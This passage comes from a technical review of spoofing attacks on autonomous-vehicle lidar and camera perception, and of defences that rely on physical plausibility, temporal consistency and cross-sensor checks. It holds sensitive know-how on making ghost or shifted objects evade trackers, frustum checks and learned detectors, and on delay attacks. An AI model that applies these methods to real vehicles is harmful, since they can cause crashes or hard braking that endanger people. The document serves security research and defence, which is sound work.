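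PhySense took 37 ms per input on average on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. Texture analysis took up most of that time. In simulation, the delay moved the vehicle's path by less than 3 cm on average.

The team also recorded 8.6 hours of driving with the cameras of a Tesla Model 3 and ran PhySense on the recordings. Accuracy was slightly lower than on the datasets because passing objects sometimes blocked the view. The defence did not use the Tesla's own software.

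Size was the simplest rule and contributed the most. Removing only that evidence reduced the share of correct labels from 98% to 70%. Removing only behaviour reduced it to 83%, only texture to 87% and only interactions to 89%.

In the adaptive attacks, 12% of the patterns that targeted texture and behaviour got past PhySense at least once, as did 7% of those optimised against its final output. None succeeded by exploiting the labels that PhySense carries over from earlier frames. No attack targeted the size estimate, although it comes from a neural network that processes the same manipulated image. The attackers also used a slow trial-and-error search, and the team concedes that an attacker with enough time and computing power could still succeed.

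### Real objects that break the rules

Real objects can look physically implausible, and a vehicle that deletes them for that reason could drive into them. A bicycle on a car's rear rack can travel at 100 km/h, and a car on a transporter doesn't touch the road. A truck 4 m tall and 2.5 m wide is only 2.5 m tall when it lies on its side, and it may block two lanes at an angle no moving truck would take.

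Xiao and colleagues argue that deleting a few real objects is tolerable because a tracker drops an object only after many missed frames. They estimate the chance of losing a distant object this way at below 0.1%. That is reasonable for random errors, but an overturned truck looks equally strange in the next frame, so the same mistake can repeat until the vehicle reaches it.

Man and colleagues recommend reporting the anomaly to the planner without an instruction to ignore the object. This would work well for the bicycle on the rack, because its label really does conflict with its path, but the planner would still have the information that something solid is ahead.

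### Fake objects that obey them

An attacker can also fake an ordinary object. A stationary car in the lane 15 m ahead is a normal size, stands on the ground and has no suspicious speed. If the attacker can supply a few hundred well-placed points, its point density is normal too. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider ghosts closer than 5 m difficult to create against modern lidars, but a moving ghost at medium range, like the one that got past CARLO, can still cause hard braking.

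Physical rules more tightly constrain an attacker who wants to change an object's label. A vehicle that knows its own speed can work out how fast other objects are moving, so an attacker can't pass off a car on a motorway as a pedestrian for long. The same attack can work in a car park, where everything moves at walking pace.

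## Does watching an object over time expose a fake?

A ghost car of normal size with a normal number of lidar points can pass every physical test on a single scan. Comparing scans over time can still expose it, because a real car comes into view at the edge of the sensor's range, from a side road or from behind something, and then moves smoothly until something hides it or it drives away. Even a car closing at 50 m/s (180 km/h) moves only 5 m between scans a tenth of a second apart. If a car appears 8 m ahead on an open road and the previous scan shows nothing within 13 m, either the previous scan missed the car or the car is fake.

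### The chi-squared gate

Trackers already make this kind of comparison. A typical tracker stores each object's position and speed, along with how uncertain it is about both. Before each scan, it predicts where the object will be, usually by assuming constant speed. It then accepts a new detection at $\mathbf{z}$ as the same object only if the detection falls close enough to the predicted position $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$:

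$$d^2 = (\mathbf{z}-\hat{\mathbf{z}})^\top S^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\hat{\mathbf{z}}) \le \gamma$$

The matrix $S$ describes how large the difference between the two positions should normally be, given the errors of the prediction and the detector. If those errors follow a normal distribution, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so the designer can calculate how often $d^2$ will exceed any threshold $\gamma$ for a genuine detection. For positions in two dimensions, $\gamma = -2\ln p$, where $p$ is the share of genuine detections that the gate rejects. A share of 1% gives $\gamma = 9.21$.

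Suppose the tracker has a car 20 m straight ahead, with the gap closing at 2 m/s. After 0.1 seconds, it predicts 19.8 m. The standard deviation is 0.5 m along the road and 0.3 m across it, and the two errors are independent. A detection 20.4 m ahead and 0.3 m to the right gives

$$d^2 = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.3}{0.3}\right)^2 = 2.44$$

so the tracker accepts it. A detection 18 m ahead and 0.6 m to the right gives

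$$d^2 = \left(\frac{-1.8}{0.5}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^2 = 16.96$$

and the tracker rejects it.

The tracker usually starts a tentative new track from a rejected detection, and confirms the track if more detections follow. A vehicle can't treat every rejection as an attack, because a gate that rejects 1% of genuine detections will reject about two every second when the vehicle is tracking 20 objects at ten scans a second. A designer could instead set the threshold at the highest value recorded when there was no attack, as GPS World describes for detecting false satellite signals, but a higher threshold also lets more attacks through.

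The gate also widens when the tracker loses an object, because the prediction becomes less certain with every missed scan. If both standard deviations double, the rejected detection scores 4.24 and passes. An attacker who briefly hides a car can therefore make it reappear farther from its true path. Researchers have also used frustum spoofing to get ghosts through such a gate.

### Predicting the scene without the newest scan

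*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents 3D-TC2, an alarm for detected objects that lack a history in earlier scans. It runs two networks in parallel. An ordinary lidar detector processes the newest scan, while MotionNet uses only the 20 scans before it, about a second of driving, to predict a top-down map of the present scene. The map is a grid in which each cell has a label such as "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "background".

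The software projects each detected box onto this grid and finds the most common label inside the box. If a real car covers 50 cells, perhaps 42 of them will have the label "vehicle" and the rest "background", so the prediction agrees with the detector. If a ghost car has just appeared, MotionNet will have predicted empty road there, so most of the cells will have the label "background" and the software will flag the car.

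The team tested 3D-TC2 on 362 nuScenes frames, each with one ghost about 8 m ahead made of at most 200 points. The table shows how many of the ghosts that fooled the detector were then flagged:

| Ghost | With the PointPillars detector | With the SECOND detector |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 348 of 353 (98.6%) | 343 of 349 (98.3%) |
| Pedestrian | 185 of 325 (56.9%) | 75 of 158 (47.5%) |
| Cyclist | 324 of 341 (95.0%) | 157 of 343 (45.8%) |

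You and colleagues also report a recall of more than 91% for cars. Recall normally means the share of attacks that a check finds, which here would be the 98%. They use it for how well the check recognises both spoofed and genuine objects, so the two figures measure different things.

The 95% for cyclists is less impressive than it looks, because the check would probably have flagged most real cyclists too. In unaltered scenes, only about 1% of the cells inside PointPillars' boxes for nearby cyclists had the correct label. The team attributes the poor results for small objects to MotionNet, which classifies pedestrians correctly about 77% of the time and cyclists about 19%. This doesn't fully explain the missed ghost pedestrians, because a network that fails to predict pedestrians should make the check flag too many of them.

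3D-TC2 might also notice when an attack hides a car it has been tracking, because the car would suddenly disappear. You et al. expect it to miss an object that is hidden from the start, because the system would have no earlier detections of that object.

### Comparing points instead of boxes

A check based on bounding boxes is affected by the detector's mistakes. A loose box around a pedestrian contains mostly road, and if the detector misses a distant cyclist for one scan, the cyclist seems to appear suddenly in the next. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) avoided boxes and tested whether the raw points could be traced to earlier scans.

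ADoPT first estimates the scene flow, which is the 3D movement of every point from one scan to the next. It fits a small neural network to each new pair of scans while the vehicle drives, so it needs no training data. The network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{Chamfer}} + 2L_{\text{coherence}}$$

The first term measures how well the moved points match the next scan by adding up the squared distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other scan, in both directions. The second term penalises neighbouring points in the same cluster for moving differently. Without it, a ghost can pull the points of a nearby real object towards itself, because that shortens the distances, and the ghost would then seem to have been present earlier.

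ADoPT next moves the points of ten earlier scans to where they should be now and lays the newest scan over them. A clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together, and ADoPT removes any cluster that contains earlier points. It then scores what remains, which appears only in the newest scan, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds 15. The score averaged 4.3 for clean frames and 35.3 for attacked ones. The plain Chamfer distance barely differed between them, at 0.11 and 0.13, because it depends more on the layout of the road than on one extra object.

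Cho's team compared ADoPT with two earlier checks on nuScenes. "Dense" ghosts had up to 200 points and "sparse" ones up to 64. The false alarm rate is the share of clean frames that a check flagged:

| | False alarms, dense test | Dense car | Dense cyclist | Dense pedestrian | False alarms, sparse test | Sparse car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 9.3% | 85.4% |
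| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 16.6% | 53.5% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% | 16.3% | 84.2% |
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 54.4% |

The dense detection rates for 3D-TC2 match those from 2021 because Cho's team reused the attacked frames. The new result from the re-test is the false alarm rate, about one clean frame in five. CARLO flagged clean and attacked frames almost equally often, which is no better than guessing. One possible reason is that CARLO depends on counting points, and the 32-beam lidar in nuScenes provides few.

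ADoPT's figures are somewhat optimistic because it used different clustering settings for dense and sparse ghosts, choosing the best balance of detections and false alarms for each. A vehicle wouldn't know which attack to expect, so it would have to use one setting for both. Even if only 4.5% of frames produced false alarms, there would be one about every two seconds at ten frames a second, if the errors were independent.

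Most of the missed ghosts touched a real object, so the clustering merged the two. Cho and colleagues consider this harmless because the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. A ghost against the far side of a parked car is harmless for that reason, but one that extends from the car into the lane could still make the vehicle brake.

The larger problem is speed, since ADoPT took 2.1 seconds per result on a server with a graphics card. A coarser version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the accuracy. The later *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) also checks whether sensor data is consistent across space and time, and is designed to detect and mitigate spoofing in real time.

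### What half a second costs

A child who runs out from behind a parked van has as little tracking history as a fake object that has just appeared. The simplest way to tell them apart is to wait and see whether the object persists, but at 20 m/s (72 km/h) the vehicle travels 10 m in half a second.

Suppose a pedestrian appears 30 m ahead and the vehicle brakes at 7 m/s² once it has confirmed the detection. If it brakes immediately, it needs 28.6 m and just manages to stop. If it waits for a time $t$, it reaches the pedestrian at a speed of

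$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(D - vt)}$$

where $v$ is the initial speed, $a$ the deceleration and $D$ the distance at which the pedestrian appeared. The formula ignores the time the brakes take to respond.

| Wait | Distance travelled while waiting | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Stops in time |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | 22 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 39 km/h |
| 0.7 s (coarser ADoPT) | 14 m | 48 km/h |
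| 2.1 s (full ADoPT) | 42 m | 72 km/h, without braking |

3D-TC2 is much faster. You and colleagues put its total time at 24 ms, in which the vehicle travels half a metre, although they took the networks' running times from earlier papers. But the check would still flag both the child and the ghost on the first scan, because both appear where MotionNet predicted background. The team says that a vehicle should put preventing a collision first, since the check can be wrong. A vehicle that follows this advice would brake for a new ghost too, at least until later scans showed that it had gone.

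### A ghost that builds up a history

The tests of 3D-TC2 and ADoPT don't support calling this kind of check "a universal defense", as *Spatiotemporal Consistency* (Muller, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does in its subtitle. Every ghost in those tests lasted for one scan and followed a series of clean ones. If an attacker sustains a ghost for a second, it appears in all 20 of the scans that MotionNet uses, and MotionNet will probably predict a vehicle there.

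Cho's team suggests, but didn't test, deleting a ghost's points as soon as ADoPT finds them. This would keep the points out of the history, so ADoPT would detect the ghost again in the next scan. But at ten scans a second, 21 more scans would arrive before the full version finished checking one. Deletion would also make false alarms much worse. If ADoPT wrongly removed a pedestrian's points from the history, the pedestrian would look new in every later scan, and ADoPT could keep removing the pedestrian.

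More recent work confirms that using several scans doesn't by itself protect a vehicle. In 2026 simulations by Zhang, Panse and colleagues, each ghost car lasted 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds. In the hardest setting, where dense ghosts stood still on the road, the detector CenterPoint accepted 32% of them using one scan and 45% using four. A different detector using eight scans accepted 54%.

The team found that these detectors rely most on the newest scan. In a test of hiding attacks, corrupting one scan raised the success rate against the four-scan CenterPoint from zero to about 47%. The rate reached about 90% when all four scans were corrupted, then fell to 15% after a single clean scan, even though the other three were still corrupted. The detectors use older scans to refine what the newest one shows, and rarely to override it. An alarm such as 3D-TC2 instead uses older scans to check the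 newest one, but none of these studies tested such an alarm against a sustained ghost.

### Why a moving ghost is the easier attack

Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider a moving ghost at medium range more feasible than one that suddenly appears close by. The tracker builds a path for the moving ghost, the prediction software extends that path into the vehicle's lane, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision, even if the ghost never comes close.

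Because trackers bridge short gaps, the spoofing can even fail on some scans without interrupting that path.

The gate hardly restricts such a ghost. In the earlier example, it accepts a detection up to 1.5 m ahead of or behind the predicted position. After 0.1 seconds, a real car braking at 8 m/s² is only 4 cm from where a constant-speed prediction puts it. An attacker can therefore place points badly and still imitate a car that brakes hard or changes lanes. PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues designed to check whether an object's path fits its label, would also accept a ghost car that moves like a car.

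Zhang, Luo and colleagues based their comparison on qualitative judgement and did not test a moving lidar ghost. They also cite earlier work in which keeping up a false prediction for six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame. Some driving software is less exposed to the attack. For example, Baidu's Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and on roads with clear markings it relies mainly on the lanes.

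### Erasing the history of a real car

An attacker can also erase a real object's history. Zhang, Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on nuScenes by switching the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle". The tracker handles the two classes separately, so it started a new track for the motorcycle. After half a second, it dropped the car's track and its record of the car's movement. The new track was still too short for the prediction software, which made no prediction for the car.

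The team changed labels in the data rather than carrying out a physical attack, and the result depends on the tracker. Still, a check that flags objects without a history as suspicious could make this attack more dangerous, because it might treat the car as a ghost. ADoPT would be less affected, since the car's points remain in the earlier scans however the detector labels them.

### Small deviations that add up

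One defence against gradual attacks is to add up small deviations that would each pass the gate. If $r_k$ is the difference between the measured and predicted value at step $k$, the cumulative sum is

$$C_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; C_k + |r_k| - b\big)$$

where $b$ is an allowance for normal errors. The software raises an alarm when $C$ exceeds a limit. With an allowance of 0.3 m and a limit of 2 m, deviations of 0.5 m add 0.2 m per scan and trigger the alarm on the eleventh. Higgins, Jha and Wallom (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, also combined two kinds of evidence, the size of the deviation and whether a reading changes over time as expected. In simulation, their method detected several types of attack on distance sensors.

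But deviations of 0.25 m never add anything to the sum, however long the attack lasts. The thesis *Securing Autonomous Vehicles with Robust Physical Invariants* describes a slow attack that gets past SAVIOR, a detector that uses such a sum to compare a vehicle's sensor readings with a model of its motion. The thesis proposes adding a lidar and checking in real time that both sensors observe the same physical reality. An attacker would then have to shift both sensors' readings at the same slow rate.

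## Can a trained network detect mismatched sensors?

Checking that a camera box and a lidar box overlap uses only a small part of what the two sensors recorded. A neural network can instead learn from examples how an image and a point cloud normally fit together, then score how badly a new pair fits. This could catch attacks that box matching and physical rules miss. For example, if an attacker delays the lidar data, every point still comes from a real object, but the points no longer match the current image.

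### Learning a shared space

A point cloud contains distances and an image contains colours, so software can't directly subtract one from the other. A common solution is to train two networks called encoders, one for each sensor, to turn the data into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. Training moves the embeddings of matching data closer together and those of mismatched data farther apart. The distance between two embeddings then measures the mismatch, and the software raises an alarm when the distance is too large.

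Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, used this method to detect when a camera and a lidar are no longer aligned. Their software projects the lidar points into the image and compares the embeddings position by position. At each position, the training loss is

$$L = (1-y)\,D^2 + y\,\max(0,\; m-D)^2$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two embeddings, $y$ is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one, and $m$ is a margin, here 4. A matching pair at a distance of 1 adds 1 to the loss, while a mismatched pair at the same distance adds $(4-1)^2 = 9$. A mismatched pair more than 4 apart adds nothing, so training concentrates on the pairs that the encoders don't yet separate. A second network then learns to classify the embeddings as aligned or misaligned.

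Matching pairs are easy to collect, because every ordinary drive produces them and nobody has to label the objects. Tahiraj's team made the mismatched pairs by rotating the lidar data by 0.5 to 5 degrees and shifting it by 4 to 10 cm. The choice of mismatched pairs largely determines what the detector learns. If every mismatched pair shifts the whole scene, the encoders may not react to a ghost car, which changes only one small area.

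### Predicting one sensor's data from the other's

Another method, reconstruction, trains a network to predict one sensor's data from the other's and uses the prediction error as the score. LIFE's prediction of what a sensor should record is similar. If the network predicts the lidar distances $\hat{d}_i$ from the camera image, the score for $n$ points could be

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - \hat{d}_i|$$

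where $d_i$ is the distance that the lidar measured.

Suppose the camera's view contains 20,000 points, and the predictions are normally off by 1.5 m on average. A ghost made of 200 points, each 10 m closer than predicted, raises the average error across the whole view by less than 10 cm, but within the ghost's part of the image the error rises from 1.5 m to 10 m. The software therefore has to score small areas separately.

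Reconstruction shows where the sensors disagree and by how many metres, but it also penalises normal differences. Yahia and colleagues give the example of a road sign that is easy to see in the image but returns few lidar points. A reconstruction network might predict a full set of points on the sign and treat the missing ones as an error. Encoders trained on matching pairs can learn to ignore such details, but they might then also miss a detail that would have revealed an attack.

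### Real data from the wrong moment

Fusion software pairs camera and lidar data by their timestamps. *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu that makes old data appear current. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network but doesn't have to alter any image or point cloud.

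The attack reduced the accuracy of two camera-lidar detectors. On KITTI, delaying the lidar by one frame cut MVXNet's average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7. On nuScenes, the same delay cut BEVFusion's average precision from 88.8 to 30.5. Delaying only the camera had almost no effect on MVXNet and reduced BEVFusion's score by 7.4%. The tracker MMF-JDT depended more on the camera, and a three-frame camera delay cut its tracking accuracy by 73%.

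The drop to 9.7 probably makes the attack look more dangerous than it is. KITTI's frames are 0.1 seconds apart, and a vehicle travelling at 36 km/h moves 1 m in that time. If the detector places a 4 m long parked car 1 m from its true position, the predicted and true boxes overlap by 3 m out of a combined 5 m, an intersection over union of 0.6. KITTI usually requires 0.7 for cars, so the car counts as missed even though the detector found it.

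Old data can also hide an object completely. In one simulated drive by Shahriar's team, Autoware failed to detect an oncoming truck and drove into it. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The team has not tried the attack on a real vehicle.

### How AION detects a delay

Shahriar and colleagues proposed AION, a defence that runs alongside the perception software. Its encoders learn from camera and lidar pairs that match, pairs recorded slightly apart in time, and pairs recorded far apart. The slightly mismatched pairs are the hardest to learn from, because consecutive frames look almost the same, but they most resemble the data a short delay would produce.

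AION compares the frames from the last five time steps. The distances between five camera embeddings and five lidar embeddings form a grid, and a method called dynamic time warping finds the cheapest path from one corner of the grid to the opposite one without going back in time. In its standard form, the cost of reaching camera frame $i$ and lidar frame $j$ is

$$C_{i,j} = D_{i,j} + \min\big(C_{i-1,j},\; C_{i,j-1},\; C_{i-1,j-1}\big)$$

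where $D_{i,j}$ is the distance between the two embeddings. If the sensors are synchronised, camera frame 3 best matches lidar frame 3, and the path follows the diagonal. If the lidar is one frame late, camera frame 3 best matches lidar frame 4, so the path moves off the diagonal. AION calculates its anomaly score from this path.

The method needs movement in the scene. If the vehicle is waiting on an empty street, all five frames look alike and the path reveals little. A short delay does little harm in that case, though, until something moves.

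### What the detection scores mean

The team reports AION's performance as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sample gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AION achieved 0.92 to 0.98 on KITTI and 0.94 to 0.97 on nuScenes. The team describes the false positive rate as low but gives no figure.

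A detector with these AUROC values could still perform quite poorly at a usable false alarm rate. Suppose the scores of clean and attacked samples follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the threshold is set to flag 1% of clean samples. A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 would then catch 37% of attacked samples, and one with 0.98 would catch 72%. At ten samples a second, either would still raise a false alarm about every ten seconds if errors were independent. This is only a rough guide, because AION's real scores may be distributed differently and a long attack gives the detector many chances to catch it.

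A later version of the paper, *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, replaces AION with a simpler detector. The detector compares three consecutive messages from each sensor and uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns the range of normal patterns from clean data and flags anything outside it. The AUROC was 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes under steady timestamp disturbances, but 0.92 and 0.88 under random ones. Random disturbances sometimes leave a few frames correctly aligned, so the disturbances are hard to distinguish from ordinary timing errors.

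AION also can't reliably detect an equal delay in both sensors, because the image and the point cloud still match. Delaying both can do more harm than delaying one. BEVFusion's average precision for cars fell to 9.6 when both sensors were one frame late, compared with 30.5 when only the lidar was delayed.

Detecting an equal delay requires another source of evidence. For example, if the vehicle has just stopped, its wheel sensors measure no movement while the delayed images and scans still show the road going past. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding such data and protecting the timestamps with cryptographic signatures. Signatures would stop an attacker from putting a new timestamp on old data, but not from shifting the clocks that produce the timestamps, so they also recommend combining several time sources.

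### Detecting a sensor that has moved

Tahiraj and colleagues tested their alignment detector on a KITTI drive with 4,541 frames, after training it on 20 other drives. It caught 98.2% of cases that combined a rotation and a shift, with no false alarms. Each check took 26.5 ms on a data-centre graphics card. The detector had learned only from errors in the sensors' relative position, but it also caught 88 to 93% of errors in the camera's internal settings, such as its focal length.

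The detector raised no false alarms partly because of how the team set up the test. The "aligned" samples were rotated by at most 0.1 degrees and the misaligned ones by at least 0.5 degrees, with nothing in between. *FlowCalib* (2026) uses the movement of lidar points between scans to check how the lidar is mounted on the vehicle. Its test was harder because aligned samples could be off by up to 0.4 degrees. It wrongly flagged 187 of 714 aligned samples, or 26%, and its overall accuracy was 81%. The two detectors also differ in method and data, so the test design may explain only part of the difference in results.

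Neither team tested an attack, but their detectors could help a vehicle work out whether a moved sensor caused an alarm.

### Attacking the detector and the perception model together

An attacker who has copies of both networks can search for a change that fools them at the same time. If $\delta$ is a change to the sensor data $x$, the attacker's problem can be written as

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; L_{\text{target}}\big(f(x+\delta)\big) + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; s(x+\delta)-\theta\big)$$

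The first term gets smaller as the output of the perception model $f$ gets closer to the one the attacker wants. The second is a penalty that applies only when the mismatch score $s$ exceeds the alarm threshold $\theta$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Because both networks are differentiable, the attacker can calculate which small change to each pixel or point reduces the total, apply it and repeat.

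An older detector has been attacked in this way. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) combined three inputs from KITTI: a camera image, lidar distances, and distances calculated from stereo images. Their odd-one-out network compares features from all three and outputs the probability that each input is the altered one and the probability that none is. The fusion software then gives less weight to the suspect input.

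The attacker knew the whole defence and could change one input by a small amount at every pixel. The attack aimed to make the complete system fail, so fooling the odd-one-out network was useful only where it helped with that. The middle columns give the average precision for cars:

| Altered input | Standard fusion | With the defence | Correct verdicts by the odd-one-out network |
|---|---|---|---|
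| None | 93.5 | 90.6 | 96.2% |
| Camera image | 14.3 | 85.1 | 93.5% |
| Lidar distances | 1.6 | 87.8 | 98.2% |
| Stereo distances | 3.6 | 89.8 | 98.0% |

The defence remained effective but flagged 3.8% of clean inputs. Comparing the finished boxes and confidence scores from each input, instead of the features, reduced correct verdicts to between 87 and 94%. This supports the idea that a network can use evidence that box matching discards.

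However, the attack used only ten search steps, so an attacker who used more might do better. It also altered the three inputs separately in software. On a real vehicle, the stereo distances come from cameras, so a pattern painted on a car could affect both the camera image and the stereo distances. The lidar would then disagree with the other two inputs, and the defence might give less weight to the only correct one.

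There is less evidence for the newer detectors. Shahriar's team did not test AION against an attacker who knew how it worked, and Tahiraj's team did not test against any attacker. *AD²* (2026) presents a learned detector for signals injected into cameras, and it also assumes that attackers do not know about the detector. It argues that an adaptive attack would need acoustic or electromagnetic patterns so precise that environmental noise would make them hard to produce. That is plausible for such signals, but that difficulty would not protect AION from an attacker who is already inside the vehicle's network and can choose the delays exactly.

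### New cities, sensors and weather

A learned detector also has to work on data unlike its training examples. The trained detectors in the mirror study did much worse when the mirror stood at an unfamiliar angle. Shahriar and colleagues warn that detectors trained on a limited range of timing patterns may fail in new driving conditions. Their one-class detector was trained on half of the clean test data in each dataset and tested on the other half, so the test included no unfamiliar set of sensors. Tahiraj's detector was trained on data from one station wagon driven in daylight, which doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise at night.

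*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of transfer. It describes a detector for false satellite positions. A model trained on images and text uses the camera and motion sensors to describe what the vehicle is doing, such as turning right, and the software compares that description with the movement implied by the satellite positions.

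To test the detector, the team made recordings in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, which was not in the training data, and then added attacks to them. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94 to 95%, compared with 23 to 32% for the same kind of model without the special training. The detector caught every attack that faked a wrong turn or made a stationary vehicle seem to move, but was only 88 to 93% accurate when the reported position froze while the vehicle kept driving.

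The approach may have succeeded partly because "turning right" means the same in every city, whereas a car's appearance in an image and a point cloud depends on the camera, the lidar and the weather. But a description as coarse as "turning right" would not reveal a ghost car or a delay of a tenth of a second. The team also excluded attacks that leave the satellite positions consistent with the other sensors.

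*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests that training without examples of particular attacks could help detectors handle new attacks. The detector still learns what is normal from its training drives, so this approach does not solve the problem of new sensors or weather. A carmaker that replaces a 64-beam lidar with a 128-beam one would probably have to retrain the encoders. It could collect the matching pairs by driving the new vehicle, but would need to drive in rain, in darkness and with dirty lenses for the detector to treat those conditions as normal.

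## What happens when the attacker makes the sensors agree?

Comparing lidar data with camera images works well for detecting false lidar points that appear where the image shows empty road. An attacker who knows about the comparison can instead place the points in line with a real car, so that they fall on the car's pixels and the image seems to confirm them. Hallyburton and colleagues named this the frustum attack.

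### Why the camera confirms a car at the wrong distance

By the projection formula given earlier, every point along a camera's line of sight lands on the same pixel. Because of this range ambiguity, a single image can't directly show that a lidar point is at the wrong distance.

The camera from the earlier examples is 1.5 m above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,140 pixels and its image centre at column 800 and row 450. A real car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall is 25 m ahead, so the camera detector draws a box from column 759 to 841 and from row 450 to 518. The attacker adds a lidar point 32 m away, 0.5 m to the right and 1 m above the road. It projects to column 818 and row 468, well inside the box. A point on the real car's rear, 0.39 m to the right, projects to the same pixel.

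A check that matches boxes gives the attacker slightly less freedom, because a distant car looks smaller. If the real car is at distance $Z$ and a ghost of the same size is directly behind it at $Z'$, the ghost's box fits inside the real car's box, and

$$\text{IoU} = \left(\frac{Z}{Z'}\right)^2$$

For the ghost at 32 m this gives 0.61, so the boxes match at a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, any ghost between 0.71 and 1.41 times the real car's distance would match, which here means 18 to 35 m. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 to allow for a calibration error of one degree would widen the range to 8–79 m.

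The attacker can only place points along the lidar's lines of sight. Because the lidar and camera are in different places, moving a point along one of these lines also shifts it in the camera image, but the shift is too small to matter much. With the lidar 30 cm above the camera, moving a point from 25 to 32 m shifts it by three pixels.

One-to-one matching seems harder to fool. If the lidar detector reports both the real car and the ghost, there are two lidar boxes for one camera box, so the ghost should be left unmatched. But the check has to exempt objects that the camera can't see, and a ghost behind a real car would seem to be hidden from the camera. The attack can also make the lidar detector miss the real car, which leaves only the ghost to match.

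### Twenty points against a real car

Hallyburton and colleagues ran more than 75 million simulated attacks on KITTI data against three lidar detectors and the four camera-lidar models from their naive spoofing tests. They also tested Baidu's Apollo on recordings from a driving simulator. They targeted every car that a model detected correctly without an attack, and injected 2 to 200 points from 10 m in front of the car to 30 m behind it.

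The team called a car attackable if at least one combination of point count and distance produced a ghost. Between 15 and 40 m, nearly 100% of cars were attackable with every model. This is a best case for the attacker, who on a real road would have to pick one combination without trying the others and might pick one that fails. Attacks very close to the real car, for example, failed because the detector merged the two objects.

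Still, the attack needed little equipment or precision. For nearly all the models, it needed fewer than 20 points on average, and in some cases two were enough. Adding points beyond 60 helped little. A random cluster worked about as well as points arranged like a car, so the attacker needs to know only roughly where the real car is. Three of the four fusion models had resisted naive ghosts far better than this attack.

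In one example, a real car 25 m away had 238 lidar points, and the team added 20 false points about 7 m behind it. Frustum PointNet, which looks for one object in each camera box, reported a car at the false points and none at the real ones. The team calls this a translation because the car seems to have moved. At 35 m, suitably placed false points made every model except EPNET miss about half of the real cars. The team didn't establish why so few points can outweigh so many, and left open whether the models fit their training data too closely or empty space is inherently easy to attack.

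The danger depends on the direction of the shift. A ghost closer than the real car can cause hard braking. In the Apollo test, Apollo processed the altered recordings, and when the team replayed its commands in the simulator, the vehicle braked hard and stopped in its lane. A ghost farther away than the real car makes the gap look larger than it is, so the vehicle may follow too closely or brake too late.

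### The earlier defences fail

The team then tried the defences from the earlier sections on nearly 25,000 frustum attacks each. The table shows the share of successful attacks that still succeeded with the defence, and the share of real objects that Shadow-Catcher wrongly rejected:

| Model | Attacks that passed CARLO | Attacks that passed Shadow-Catcher | Real objects rejected by Shadow-Catcher |
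|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum PointNet | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNET | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| PointPillars (lidar only) | 100% | 91.0% | 68.0% |

CARLO missed 99.9% and 92.3% of attacks on the other two lidar detectors. With SVF, the detector design that adds a front view, 90.3% of attacks got through. In the front view, the false points lie among the real car's points, where a car would be expected.

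CARLO fails because it counts the points behind an object, and the real car blocks nearly all the pulses that would otherwise land behind the ghost. In the example with 20 points, the ghost's frustum contains about 145 of the real car's 238 points. If five pulses pass the real car and land beyond the ghost, the ratio of points behind the ghost to all points in the frustum is $5/(145+20+5) = 0.03$, which is lower than for many real cars.

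However, every ghost in these defence tests stood 5 to 16 m behind the real car. CARLO should do much better against a ghost in front. At 18 m, a car-sized frustum would contain about 460 pulses. If the attacker replaces 20 of them, the other 440 land behind the ghost and the ratio is 0.96. With 200 false points, the ratio is still 0.57. The near-perfect pass rates therefore apply to attacks that make a car look farther away, and are little evidence of how attacks meant to cause braking would fare.

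### Why Shadow-Catcher's two sets of results differ

Hau and colleagues reported that Shadow-Catcher caught 94% of ghosts and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. In the re-test, it accepted ghosts more often than real objects. With Frustum-ConvNet, for instance, it accepted 81% of ghosts and 30% of real objects.

The frustum attack explains the ghosts that Shadow-Catcher accepted. Each one is in a real car's shadow, so the space behind it is empty, as it would be behind a real object. The attack doesn't explain why Shadow-Catcher rejected so many real objects.

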